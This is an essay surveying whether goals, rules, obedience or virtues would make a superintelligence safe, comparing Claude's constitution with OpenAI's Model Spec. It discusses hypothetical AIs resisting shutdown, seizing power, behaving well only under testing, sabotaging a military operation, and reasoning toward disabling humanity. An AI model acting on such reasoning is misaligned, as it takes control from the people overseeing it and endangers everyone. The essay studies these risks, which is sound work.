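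In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would take over and create a world that is worthless to us. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) accepts much of this. He grants the worry about value fragility for long-term goals, and thinks current methods are unlikely to get such goals exactly right.

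He concludes that developers should build systems that follow instructions and reject "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, rather than systems whose safety depends on having the right long-term goals. Even perfect goals would not be enough to prevent a takeover, because a system that cares only about outcomes and can easily take control has a reason to take it from fallible people.

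Carlsmith thinks the motives that make a system reject rogue options may be good enough if they are nearly right. He compares two tasks for an image model: picking out the photographs that contain cats, and producing the most cat-like image possible. A model with a slightly odd idea of a cat can do well at the first task, even with photographs unlike those in its training. The second task requires it to search for an extreme case, where a small oddity could make a large difference. Refusing to seize power is more like the first task, because the system only needs to recognise the forbidden options and reject them.

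He makes the same point with an AI that cares about "schmonesty", an invented concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. The AI is still safe if the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets. People's ideas of honesty differ too. If Bob and Sally agree about nearly all everyday cases and you trust Sally in an unusual one, a slight difference in Bob's concept doesn't by itself show that he would behave badly there.

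The constraint must also outweigh whatever the system would gain by breaking it. Carlsmith accepts that people will want AI systems to pursue some long-term aims, such as making money over ten years. Such a system has some reason to break the law, so its motive to obey the law must be stronger. A weaker motive can be enough if developers limit the system's opportunities to go rogue, since a system that could succeed in only a few ways has less to gain from trying.

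Carlsmith admits several gaps in the argument. The best known is the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem, in which a system barred from one harmful act finds a similar one that its rules do not cover. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to manipulate the town, and the rule correctly identifies 99% of them. That would be an excellent score for an image classifier, but it leaves ten ways open. If manipulation achieves the system's goal better than honest persuasion, the system will choose one of the ten. The comparison with cat photographs is therefore too favourable when the system is searching for whatever its rules have missed.

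It is also hard to decide how much weight a constraint should have. If a constraint against lying has too little weight, the system will lie whenever it would gain enough by lying. If the constraint is absolute, the system may put avoiding anything that could possibly count as a lie ahead of all its other goals. Carlsmith therefore favours constraints with a large but finite weight, which are closer to threshold rules than to Kant's absolute prohibition on lying.

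Other gaps concern what happens after training. The system might behave well only because it knows people are testing it, or its good behaviour might not carry over to situations where it has real power. It might refuse to lie but build another system that lies for it. Its concept of lying might stop fitting the world as its understanding changes. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects more generally that adding rules to a goal-seeking system leaves its planning at odds with its constraints, a conflict researchers had hoped corrigibility would avoid.

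Carlsmith is most optimistic about systems of intermediate ability, which could help people make later systems safe. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems to reject power if they have strange drives, and he hopes researchers will find a better method before anyone builds a full superintelligence. His argument gives a reason to prefer rules to long-term goals in earlier systems, but it supports relying on rules less strongly once a system can outthink everyone who wrote them.

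### Rules are cheaper to apply and easier to check

Another practical argument for rules is that they require less calculation than consequentialism. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, lists relative technical tractability among the attractions of rules but disputes that they would make AI safe.

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates the problem with a salad bar. Choosing every ingredient that tastes good on its own takes one check per ingredient, but the chosen ingredients may taste bad together, like sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. To be sure of finding the best salad, you have to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients make 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 possible salads, which would take about 34 years to check at one per second. A computer checking a billion combinations per second would take 13 days for 50 ingredients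 and about 38 million years for 80.

Action plans raise the same difficulty, because measures that work well separately may work badly together. Stenseke reports that Lindner and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether a plan is morally permissible. Under two deontological tests, the time needed grows in proportion to the length of the plan. The utilitarian test is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for problems of that kind. A superintelligence would presumably use good approximations, but then it could not be sure it had found the best plan.

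Rules save computation only if the system can recognise when a rule applies and the rule gives the right answer whenever it does. For a self-driving car, much of "do not harm others" means avoiding collisions, but a robot in a classroom may have endless ways to cause harm, and the safest way for it to obey the rule might be to do nothing. Stenseke concludes that rules take little computation to apply only because someone has already worked out what they need to cover.

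Much of that work is gathering information, as the Golden Rule shows. If the system checks three options against ten of its own preferences, it makes 30 checks. If it checks them against ten preferences for each of 5,000 residents, it makes 150,000. A computer can do either almost instantly, but the second version requires it to know what every resident wants. The first version doesn't need that information because it ignores how people differ, so under it a judge who would hate to go to prison could never send anyone there.

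Rules also make it easier for people to predict and check what a system does. If a rule forbids it from showing residents misleading news, an inspector can compare the news it showed them with the facts. Checking whether it chose the best possible outcome is harder, because the inspector would have to work out what would have happened under every alternative. Vague rules lose much of this advantage. Courts interpret vague human laws, and a superintelligence's rules would probably need something similar.

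Many consequentialists accept rules for these reasons. Rule utilitarians ask which rules would do the most good if people followed them. A driver who stops at a red light need not work out whether stopping will do any good this time, because the rule does good overall. The philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished everyday moral thinking, which relies on simple rules, from the thinking of an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses, who could do without such rules. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noticed that his friendly AI plays the part of Hare's archangel.

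If rules are only approximations, a superintelligence should drop any rule it can reliably improve on. It would probably keep some, since even a superintelligence can't compare every plan, and people would still want to know what it was going to do. But it would have no reason to follow a rule against manipulation when it knew manipulating people would turn out better, all effects included.

### One violation to prevent five

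The paradox of deontology arises when one AI system can stop another from manipulating five towns only by manipulating one itself. If manipulation is bad enough to forbid, it seems odd to forbid the act that would minimise it. Nozick raised this problem for his own view. He considered a "utilitarianism of rights", which would aim to minimise rights violations, and rejected it because it would let people use an innocent person to protect others.

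Agent-relative rules govern each agent's own acts, which explains why the first system may refuse. That does not fully explain Carlsmith's example of an agent that will not lie now even if its honesty will predictably lead it to tell five lies later. An agent that wanted to minimise its own lies would tell the one lie now. A strict constraint therefore has to apply to what the agent is doing now.

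| Goal or rule | One lie now would prevent five by another system | One lie now would prevent five of its own later |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise everyone's lies | Lie | Lie |
| Minimise its own lies | Refuse | Lie |
| Do not lie now | Refuse | Refuse |

The strict version is useful for corrigibility. A system that tries to obey as many instructions as possible over its lifetime has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't obey any while it is off. Carlsmith wants a system to shut down when instructed because that is what following instructions requires at that moment.

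Some critics see this as a kind of incoherence. Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful agents will tend to maximise one consistent utility function, because others can exploit agents that don't. For example, an agent with circular preferences might pay for a series of trades that leaves it back where it started. Carlsmith replies that an agent can rank its options consistently at each moment while caring especially about not lying at that moment. The agent may lose something by doing so, but perhaps not much. He adds that people who want to succeed in life usually gain more from charisma and energy than from becoming impossible to exploit in this way.

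Strict constraints also make some threats useless. If a system will do anything to minimise manipulation, someone who wants it to manipulate one town can threaten to manipulate five. A system that is strictly forbidden to manipulate has no reason to comply. But if the threat is real, residents of the five towns can reasonably ask why that system's clean record should matter more than what happens to them, and the question gets harder to answer if there are five thousand towns. A threshold rule, which lifts the constraint when enough harm is at stake, would eventually allow the violation, but people would also know how large a threat they need to make.

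### The price on the flood plain

Hooker's account of autonomy helps explain what respecting the residents involves. He treats a decision as a conditional plan. If you step into the road to catch a bus, your plan is to cross if no car is coming. Someone who pulls you away from a car you have not seen is acting in line with that plan. If the residents have not heard about the flood, someone who stops them from staying could be acting in line with their plan too. But the system has clearly warned them, so if they believe the warning and still choose to stay, both B and C go against their plan.

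The answer is less clear if they think the forecast is wrong. They may then be planning to stay because they see no real danger, which makes them more like the person who hasn't seen the car. A simple rule against coercion would still protect their vote, so it protects them more than Hooker's principle does. Hooker also allows force to prevent unethical acts, as long as it prevents nothing else. If it is wrong to keep children on a flood plain, this might justify moving the children, but it would not justify moving every adult.

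If the system accepts the vote, the expected number of deaths is 100, but the rules allow it to reduce this number by honest means. It could answer questions, help anyone who wants to leave, and keep rescue boats ready. If the boats would save 600 of the 1,000 people a flood would otherwise kill, the expected number would fall to 40.

Whether to accept the remaining deaths depends on the reason for having the rules. Someone who thinks that manipulation wrongs the residents can accept these deaths even if the system's forecast is perfect, because the residents are entitled to take the risk, though this is harder to say of their children. Someone who wants rules only because the system might be faulty should accept the deaths only as long as letting the system override votes would probably cause more.

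## Character and obedience as alternatives to both

Designers who doubt that they can write good goals or complete rules can instead build a system that does what authorised people ask and accepts correction from them. On the flood plain, such a system doesn't need a view on whether the town should move, because it follows instructions from others, such as the town council. Alternatively, designers can try to give the system a good character and let it judge each case, as patients trust a good doctor to handle a case that no textbook covers. The companies behind today's leading systems combine both approaches with firm rules.

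### Keeping the decision with people

The main argument for obedience is that an AI developer should not settle moral questions for its users. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, for instance, OpenAI wants the model to write the plan without first asking the user to justify selling tobacco.

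Even if a system were more intelligent, people would still need to choose how it should behave. OpenAI points out that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, which has objective standards of success. But people disagree about what "helpful and safe" means. If those words were a model's only instruction, the model would decide what to refuse, and people would have no written rule to debate.

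Accepting correction also protects people if the system's values turn out to be bad. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, argues that a system with good values loses little by letting people stop it, while a system with bad values could cause a catastrophe if people can't stop it. Amanda Askell wrote most of the document, and Joe Carlsmith, who argued that rules tolerate more error than goals, wrote significant parts.

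Suppose that people will sometimes stop a sound system by mistake, causing 10 deaths, and that a faulty system would kill 10,000 people if nobody could stop it. If 2% of systems are faulty, accepting correction loses 9.8 expected lives (0.98 × 10) and saves 200 (0.02 × 10,000). It loses more lives than it saves only when fewer than about 0.1% of systems are faulty. Askell and Carlsmith think that nobody can yet verify a system's values well enough to trust it that much.

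### Who gives the orders

This calculation assumes that the people in charge mean well, but an obedient system will follow bad orders as readily as good ones. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) describes an imagined general who is planning a coup. He tells the AI building a new regiment to make the regiment loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. The AI itself obeys the law but has no rule against creating other AIs that don't, so it complies.

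Human subordinates sometimes refuse orders. In 1991, the leaders of a coup in the Soviet Union ordered a special forces unit to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused and the coup collapsed. Askell and Carlsmith argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens. If AI systems can do all this work and never refuse, that protection against seizures of power disappears.

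The same problem arises on a smaller scale on the flood plain. A fully obedient system will covertly change the residents' minds (option B) or move them by force (option C) if the council tells it to, so the residents are only as free as the council allows.

Part of the answer is to distinguish refusing an order from resisting correction. An accountant who won't falsify the books can still hand over the office keys when the company fires her. Askell and Carlsmith use "corrigible" in this sense. Claude may refuse to take part in a project it finds abhorrent, but it may not lie, sabotage work or escape to prevent people from stopping or retraining it.

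A system like this would refuse the general's order, but the general might then have it retrained until it agreed. Askell and Carlsmith address one version of this problem by letting Claude stop supporting correction by anyone who steals the model or bypasses Anthropic's official decision-making. This exception doesn't help if the official process reaches a terrible decision. They acknowledge that a fully corrigible AI is dangerous because its good behaviour depends on the people at the top.

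### Would obedience wrong the system?

A further objection is that an obedient system might itself be a victim. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, calls a system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. By a "person" he means any being with moral standing similar to a human's, perhaps because it is conscious and can suffer or flourish. His argument has two premises:

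1. Safe and aligned systems cannot reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression.
2. Any system with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both.

It follows that no system with humanlike moral standing should be safe and aligned.

His main example is Klara, the "Artificial Friend" in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara wants nothing more than to serve a girl called Josie, and at the end of the book she stands in a junkyard, contentedly remembering her years of service. Schwitzgebel thinks her makers created a slave who could not want to be free. He thinks her happiness doesn't excuse them, because she lacks the self-respect to see that she matters as much as Josie does.

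He argues that it would be odd to respect every person except yourself. It would be like seeing a train full of passengers in a mirror, realising that one of them is you, and deciding that this passenger alone deserves no respect.

Petersen has defended AI servants by comparing them with employees. If a person can reasonably choose to wash dishes for a living, so can an AI designed to enjoy it. Schwitzgebel replies that self-respecting employees quit if conditions get bad enough. Likewise, a soldier may admirably die to save a child, but it would be a mistake to die to spare a friend a 5% risk of death. A fully safe and aligned AI would have to make both sacrifices.

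The objection doesn't apply to systems without humanlike moral standing. Schwitzgebel doesn't expect us to have a reliable way to identify such standing within twenty years, so he advises against designing safe and aligned systems unless we know they lack it. He recognises that classical utilitarians will probably disagree, because a world full of delighted servants contains much pleasure and little suffering.

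He also allows an exception if a safe and aligned superintelligence were the only way to save humanity. Many people who want the first superintelligence to be obedient believe something close to this. His argument is therefore stronger against filling the world with contented AI servants than against building one such system in an emergency.

### Virtues in place of goals, rules and obedience

In *Aligning to Virtues* (2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that goals, rules and obedience each create a power struggle.

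An AI that pursues outcomes has a reason to acquire power. This brings it into conflict with people who reject its values, people who share its values but disagree about how to pursue them, and people who don't trust it to keep its word once it is in charge. Ngo thinks these conflicts would arise even if the AI's goal combined everyone's values, as CEV is meant to, or expressed the true morality.

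Rules make an AI safer but less flexible. A million AIs telling their owners to sell the same share at the same moment could crash the market, even though one AI giving that advice does no harm. A fixed rule will often be too strict or too loose, so people will fight over who gets to write it. They will also fight over access to the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone who has them can remove the rules by retraining the model.

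Obedient AIs can greatly harm everyone except the person they obey, through anything from terrorism to totalitarian rule, so people will compete to control them. Ngo finds it hard to separate the danger of an AI that seeks power from the danger of an AI that obeys a power-seeking person.

He proposes instead to give AI systems the virtues he would look for in a politician, such as integrity, honour, kindness and dutifulness. He expects virtues to carry over to new situations better than rules do. A system that follows a rule against lying could still push the flood-plain residents to leave by showing them nothing but true stories about drowned towns. An honest system would try to make sure they understood their own risk.

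Ngo claims several other advantages:

- **Knowledge of its situation.** Developers will find it increasingly hard to hide from an AI who is giving it orders and how many copies of it exist. A virtuous AI can use this knowledge, for example by treating an order from a president differently from the same order from a private citizen.
- **Resistance to misuse.** A firmly honest AI may find ways to stay honest even when somebody tries to train it to do harm. Companies might then be able to release its weights without much risk.
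- **Cooperation.** Honest AIs can trust one another and give one another reasons to stay honest.
- **Agreement.** People who disagree about whether a politician is good for the country often agree about whether that politician is brave or honest.

The second advantage, firmness, could also be a danger. If training gives a system a slightly wrong idea of kindness, that mistake will be hard to correct. Developers would need to be confident about the system's virtues before making them durable, and people would have strong reason to fight over which virtues to include.

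Several commenters on the essay doubted that people really agree about virtues. One asked whom the system should be kind to, what it should be dutiful towards, and whether its honour would be the sort that leads to killings. People who all want a kind system can still disagree about B, because one kind adviser might respect the flood plain vote while another might secretly change it to keep families from drowning.

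Ngo admits that virtues give an AI more leeway, which makes it harder to tell whether training has worked. He replies that this will be increasingly true of AI systems anyway. Even so, choosing virtues means giving up rules that are easier to check. Another commenter noted that developers sometimes need to deceive a model, for instance by staging a fake opportunity to misbehave. They run such tests because they don't yet know whether the model is virtuous, so they can't rely on its virtue to keep the results valid if it knows it is being tested.

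A committed consequentialist asked whether anyone would want the US aviation regulator run by an AI that was perfectly honest and fair but didn't think hard about results, since what matters there is whether planes crash. Someone else answered that a superintelligence whose only goal was to prevent crashes would destroy every plane and everyone able to build one. Both examples are extreme. Another reply observed that if you love someone, you naturally want things to go well for them, so a virtuous system would have to think about outcomes too.

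Somebody also has to choose the virtues. One commenter suspected that this would mean working out which virtues have the best consequences. A reply proposed combining several methods: relying on the cultural processes that gave us our present virtues, letting different people develop different virtues in different AIs, comparing new virtues with qualities we already value, and considering their consequences. On this account, consequentialist reasoning is part of choosing a character, even if the resulting system doesn't use it for every decision.

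### How much difference character could make

The same consequentialist worried that an AI committed to playing fair would lose to a less scrupulous rival. MacAskill and Davidson take up a broader version of this worry. They define character as stable dispositions that shape how an agent handles ethically significant situations. A system that rigidly follows rules has a character in this sense, and so does an obedient one.

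They expect AI systems to take part in almost all of the world's most important decisions, and compare AI companies to employers choosing the future workforce for all of humanity. A single decision can matter enormously. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite alert that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. The rules required him to report an attack, and his report would very likely have led to full retaliation. He correctly judged that the alert was a false alarm and did not report it.

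Another of their examples shows how independence can backfire. The military uses an AI with an exemplary character. The AI reasonably concludes that an operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president calls the AI a dangerous ideological weapon, and a competitor's purely obedient model replaces it. In a second version, the AI also follows clear rules about military work, which both parties helped to write and the public had a chance to test. It helps with the operation, and the military continues to use it.

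Competition may leave companies little freedom to choose a character. Customers may prefer AIs that rarely refuse, governments may demand obedience in military systems, and determined users can evade refusals by splitting a task into innocent-looking parts. MacAskill and Davidson accept that this narrows the choice considerably, but point out that Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in meaningful ways. Constitutional crises are also rare, so markets put little pressure on how an AI would behave in one, and companies could improve that behaviour at almost no cost.

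Early choices could also shape what people expect of AI. If the first widely used AIs refuse to help with unethical projects, the public may be horrified by one that helps, whereas if the first ones act as pure tools, people may find it natural for an AI to assist with anything legal.

MacAskill and Davidson distinguish "obedient" AIs, which follow instructions except in rare cases, from "ethical" ones, which steer towards the long-term interests of users or society. They don't claim the ethical AI's choice is right in any of their examples, and they think the best world probably contains AIs with many different characters.

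They do suggest a way to reach a settlement, which they call compromise alignment. Developers would work out what a broad coalition of those with military and political power could accept, get the members' agreement in advance and, ideally, let them verify that the AIs comply. For example, two rival countries could negotiate a constitution for their AI systems, so that neither had to fear the other's AIs overthrowing its government. This might prevent a war, but the agreement could still be unfair to people without power.

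### Claude's constitution

A commenter on Ngo's essay described Claude's constitution as very much a virtue-ethics document. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent", and they care more about how it acts than about its moral theories. But they also limit its judgment with firm rules and a strong priority on accepting oversight.

The firm rules are seven hard constraints. Claude must never:

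- give serious help to people seeking biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons that could cause mass casualties
- give serious help to attacks on critical infrastructure or safety systems
- create cyberweapons or malicious code that could do significant damage
- clearly and substantially undermine Anthropic's ability to oversee and correct advanced AI
- take part in an attempt to kill or disempower most of humanity
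- help anyone seize unprecedented and illegitimate absolute control over a society, its military or its economy
- generate child sexual abuse material.

Like Nozick's side constraints, Claude's seven constraints rule out some options before Claude weighs the rest. Claude can always comply with all seven by refusing to act. A persuasive argument for violating one should make Claude more suspicious. The constraints are also agent-relative, so Claude may not undermine appropriate human oversight even to stop someone else's biological attack. Askell and Carlsmith accept this drawback for the sake of predictability.

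Anthropic leaves most other decisions to Claude's judgment, partly because it fears that narrow rules teach the wrong lesson. If it trained Claude to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people.

Anthropic also avoids committing Claude to one theory of what "good" means. If there is a true, universal ethics, Anthropic hopes Claude will follow it. If not, it wants Claude to follow whatever consensus would emerge if humanity's moral traditions developed in ways people endorsed, an idea close to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). If there is no such consensus, Claude should follow the ideals in its constitution, refined through further reflection.

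Outside the hard constraints, Claude has four priorities, in descending order: safety, ethics, Anthropic's more specific guidelines, and helpfulness. Safety here mainly means not undermining human oversight. Higher priorities should generally take precedence, but Claude weighs all four together rather than using lower ones only to break ties. Askell and Carlsmith put safety above ethics because training may have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing. They put ethics above the guidelines, so Claude should disobey a guideline that requires something clearly unethical, but it should still let Anthropic shut it down.

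Anthropic describes a scale from full corrigibility to full autonomy, and places Claude somewhat closer to the corrigible end than it thinks is ultimately ideal. If Claude discovers that a business using it is running a huge fraud, it should normally raise its concerns or stop work rather than act on its own, because it may be missing context or someone may be trying to trick it. Anthropic wants Claude to act on its own only when the evidence leaves almost no doubt and an enormous amount is at stake, and expects to give it more room to do so as trust grows.

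In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Yuval Shany praises Anthropic for openly discussing awkward points, including a general precedence for its interests over those of users. The constitution gives those interests a more limited role. Claude should be careful not to cause Anthropic legal or reputational harm, but should not otherwise favour the company when deciding how to help people.

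### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more heavily on obedience. Its centre is a chain of command with five levels of authority:

1. **Root:** rules that nobody can override in a conversation
2. **System:** rules that OpenAI can vary, for example according to a user's age
3. **Developer:** instructions from businesses that build products on the model
4. **User:** instructions from the person using it
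5. **Guideline:** defaults that context alone can override.

When instructions conflict, the one from the higher level takes precedence. Root rules are mostly prohibitions, covering such things as catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

The model still needs judgment to interpret unclear instructions and limit side effects. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, for instance, it might suggest archiving them so the user can get them back. But it should not use its judgment to find new goals. One root rule forbids it from pursuing anything its instructions don't call for, including its own survival, extra resources or the enforcement of morality.

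MacAskill and Davidson imagine an AI managing a company's logistics that notices a member of a doomsday cult ordering DNA samples and laboratory equipment. Under OpenAI's rule, the AI should not report the customer on its own initiative. OpenAI itself monitors for misuse and may refer a case to the police after human review if there is an imminent threat of serious harm.

The two companies also treat honesty differently. Askell and Carlsmith want it to work almost like a hard constraint, so that Claude doesn't even tell white lies. OpenAI makes truthfulness a user-level default, which explicit instructions can override.

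OpenAI has updated the Spec twice since the October 2025 version. Its *Model Release Notes* list new principles for teenage users in December 2025 and further changes in August 2026, including guidance on false premises and on being clear about a model's limits. Neither notice mentions a change to the chain of command.

| | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Firm rules | Seven hard constraints | Root rules, plus system rules that only OpenAI can change |
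| Judgment | Most decisions, including how to weigh harm against freedom | Interpreting instructions, applying defaults and limiting side effects |
| Obedience | Accept oversight, but refuse clearly unethical requests | Follow all applicable instructions and pursue no other goals |
| Ranking | Safety, ethics, guidelines, helpfulness, all weighed together within the hard constraints | Root, system, developer, user, guideline |
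| Users' autonomy | Respect choices within a person's own life, even dangerous ones | Give users as much freedom as is safe and feasible |
| Concentration of power | Refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, even for Anthropic | OpenAI promises not to allow uses that undermine human autonomy or civic participation |

Askell and Carlsmith give Claude three things to consider about concentrated power: whether people are gaining it by a fair process, whether elections, courts or other checks still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. The OpenAI promise in the table is about how the company will let people use its models. OpenAI also wants to spread access to AI widely, so that a few people don't control it or take most of its benefits.

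### Claude's constitution on the flood plain

Askell and Carlsmith wrote for current models, but their priorities can also apply to the superintelligence advising the town. One of their warning signs of manipulation is Claude influencing people in a way it would not be comfortable telling them about, or that would upset them if they found out. Option B fits both descriptions. It also fails the test of acting openly, and it takes the decision away from a fair vote.

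Option C is harder to reject on every ground they offer. They want Claude to avoid drastic action on its own authority, and to accept a somewhat worse expected outcome in return for a lower risk of an extreme one. But here accepting the vote risks a disaster, while moving everyone is certain to work. Taken alone, their preference for less risk would therefore support C. The residents' right to govern themselves counts against it, as do the limits on what the people overseeing the system have authorised it to do.

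Respect for autonomy also doesn't fully justify accepting the vote (option A). Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to let adults take risks with their own lives, but the vote also endangers children and the residents who wanted to leave. Option A, combined with a frank warning and help for anyone who decides to go, probably fits the constitution best.

None of the seven hard constraints clearly covers manipulating one town, so the case against B depends on judgment. Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should "basically never" deceive people. That leaves open what Claude should do if 100,000 people were expected to die, much like a threshold rule with no stated threshold.

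If the council ordered B, Claude should refuse. If Anthropic told it to stop advising the town, Claude could object, but it should not resist, even if the residents would then vote without hearing its warning.

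## Whether rules would make a superintelligence safe

D'Alessandro argues that a superintelligence could seriously endanger people even if training made it follow a respectable set of moral rules exactly, because a system can be moral without being safe. He calls a system morally aligned if it has rules that can rate almost any act open to it, those rules largely decide what it does, and they have a good claim to be called moral. A system that gave moral permissibility a weight of 0.2 and saving resources a weight of 0.8 would not qualify. He calls a system safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people, and he focuses on outcomes that anyone would consider harmful, such as human extinction.

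A system can be safe or moral without being both. A rude and dishonest chatbot is safe if it can talk only to a few researchers who know to ignore it. A consequentialist system that sacrifices human test subjects for a greater total good may follow its moral theory perfectly, but it isn't safe. When safety and morality conflict and the risk is catastrophic, D'Alessandro thinks designers should choose safety.

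"Moral" has a weak meaning here, since it also covers the rules of a popular but mistaken theory. If most people found that their favourite theory recommended extinction, they would take this as strong evidence against the theory. D'Alessandro doubts that we can rely on an AI to do the same, because it may lack the common sense, self-doubt and social pressure that hold people back. This is plausible for a system that reasons strictly from a few principles. But his definition also covers a system trained to imitate everyday moral judgments, which would presumably include the judgment that ending humanity is wrong.

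### From avoiding harm to opposing births

Many deontologists today reject absolute rules. They hold instead that reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons for benefiting them. This harm-benefit asymmetry explains why you may not kill one person to save one other, but perhaps may kill one to save a million. D’Alessandro shows how it could lead, in five steps, to the conclusion that having children is wrong:

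1. Having a child causes a person to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits to the child are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. Therefore, having a child is wrong.

The philosopher David Benatar reaches the same conclusion by arguing that most human lives are very bad. The five-step version doesn't depend on that claim, because even a good life can fail the test in step 3.

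Suppose the asymmetry multiplies every harm by *m*. A life with 100 units of good and 20 units of bad scores 100 − 20*m*, which is negative if *m* is greater than 5. As a remedy, D'Alessandro considers counting harms only twice, which would give this life a score of 60. But the same multiplier also applies to Transplant, in which a surgeon could kill one patient to save five. The operation scores 5 − *m*, so a multiplier of 2 permits it. Both scores turn negative when *m* exceeds 5, so no multiplier forbids the operation while permitting someone to create the life.

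D'Alessandro argues that the closer a theory comes to weighing harms and benefits equally, the more it looks like consequentialism. A deontologist can answer that harms should not get the same extra weight in every case. Taking a patient's organs without consent is a different kind of act from conceiving a child who will have ordinary troubles, and a rule against the first need not cover the second.

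A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, offers two replies to step 4. The benefits of a typical life may vastly exceed its harms, and perhaps each person should be the judge of that. Someone who has been ill for years may still be very glad to exist. The post also notes that most deontologists who have thought hard about having children don't think it wrong, so the asymmetry they believe in is probably too weak to support the argument. These are good reasons to think that rule-based ethics, as most people hold it, doesn't make it wrong to have children. These reasons would not help if designers wrote one strong asymmetry into a system and never checked its consequences.

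### The paralysis argument

In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) derive from the asymmetry the even stranger conclusion that we should do as little as possible. If you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay other drivers. Some of them may conceive a child that day, and a difference of milliseconds is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so that a different child is born. Everything that child does is partly a result of your trip, including its effects on who else is born. Over the centuries, some of these people will cause fatal road accidents and others will prevent them.

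You have no reason to expect more harm than benefit from the trip. But if harms weigh more than benefits, equal amounts of each count against it. Staying at home looks better because most deontologists also think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. They would say, for instance, that you may not run over one person on your way to save five from drowning. People will still die in accidents if you stay at home, but you will only have allowed those deaths.

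MacAskill and Mogensen compare going shopping to shaking a sealed box that contains a pair of enchanted dice. You get a dollar for shaking the box, but a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone. Most deontologists would say you shouldn't shake it, yet going shopping is much the same gamble, with groceries in place of the dollar.

The paralysis argument is meant as an objection to deontology, not as advice to do nothing. MacAskill and Mogensen think the best way out is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, so that the expected benefits are large enough to justify the harms. If they are right, rules would not give a superintelligence modest aims. It would have to either do almost nothing or spend all its time trying to steer the far future, much as a consequentialist system might. The post *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* questions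 whether even this would end the paralysis, because anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes suffering on an enormous scale more likely, and a strong asymmetry between harms and benefits gives that suffering extra weight.

Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, finds a better answer. Remote harms can count, since it would be wrong to tip a chemical into a well if you knew it would eventually turn poisonous. Unruh instead compares two things Ann might do on a motorway bridge. She might place a rock on the rail, where it is likely to fall on the traffic, or she might swap a rock already there for an identical one. The new rock will probably fall at a different moment, so it may hit a different driver. If it does, Ann will have caused that driver's injuries, but the swap didn't increase anyone's risk.

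Unruh argues that everyday acts are like the swap. A trip to the supermarket is as likely to prevent any particular future person's early death as to cause it. Because the trip raises nobody's risk, the special reason against doing harm is much weaker.

MacAskill and Mogensen anticipated this kind of reply. They imagine a community considering whether to buy an AI-controlled ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of people on board. The ambulance could improve everyone's chances of survival, but buying it still seems wrong. Unruh answers that the constraint applies to each harm separately, so a benefit elsewhere can't cancel a harm. The ambulance increases everyone's risk of being run over, even if it reduces their overall risk of dying.

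*The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) states the same view as a general principle: when an act raises nobody's risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. D'Alessandro says in a footnote that this is the correct response to the paralysis argument. The argument is therefore a poor reason to fear rule-based systems.

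Unruh's answer depends on our not knowing whom an act will harm. If a superintelligence could foresee that a trip would lead to a particular person's death, the trip would raise that person's risk, and the constraint would apply again. The answer also fits acts that replace one future person with another better than it fits acts that add people, such as settling other planets. A system that accepted the five-step argument could still object to acts that add people.

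### From refusing to help to stopping people

A system that thought births were wrong might simply refuse to help with fertility treatment, or switch itself off. If its constraints were agent-relative, it would have no duty to stop other people from having children. But D’Alessandro points out that if the system kept refusing, its makers would probably replace it, and that it might also worry about its own future actions.

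Suppose the system expects people to use it, or a later version of it, to settle the galaxy or create vast numbers of digital minds. It would then help create perhaps 10²³ beings, compared with about 10¹⁰ people alive today. If its goal is to commit as few wrongs as possible over its lifetime, painlessly killing or disabling everyone now would look like an easy choice, since this would prevent 10¹³ wrongful creations for each living person. Even at a 1% chance that people would use it this way, the expected number of beings created would be 10²¹.

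The argument assumes that the system would feel responsible for what later versions do. D'Alessandro compares the system to someone who learns that brain surgery will turn them into a murderous sadist, and who would surely feel obliged to prevent the crimes. He admits that the comparison is less clear for a separate copy, though the system might still feel responsible for the copy, as a parent does for a child.

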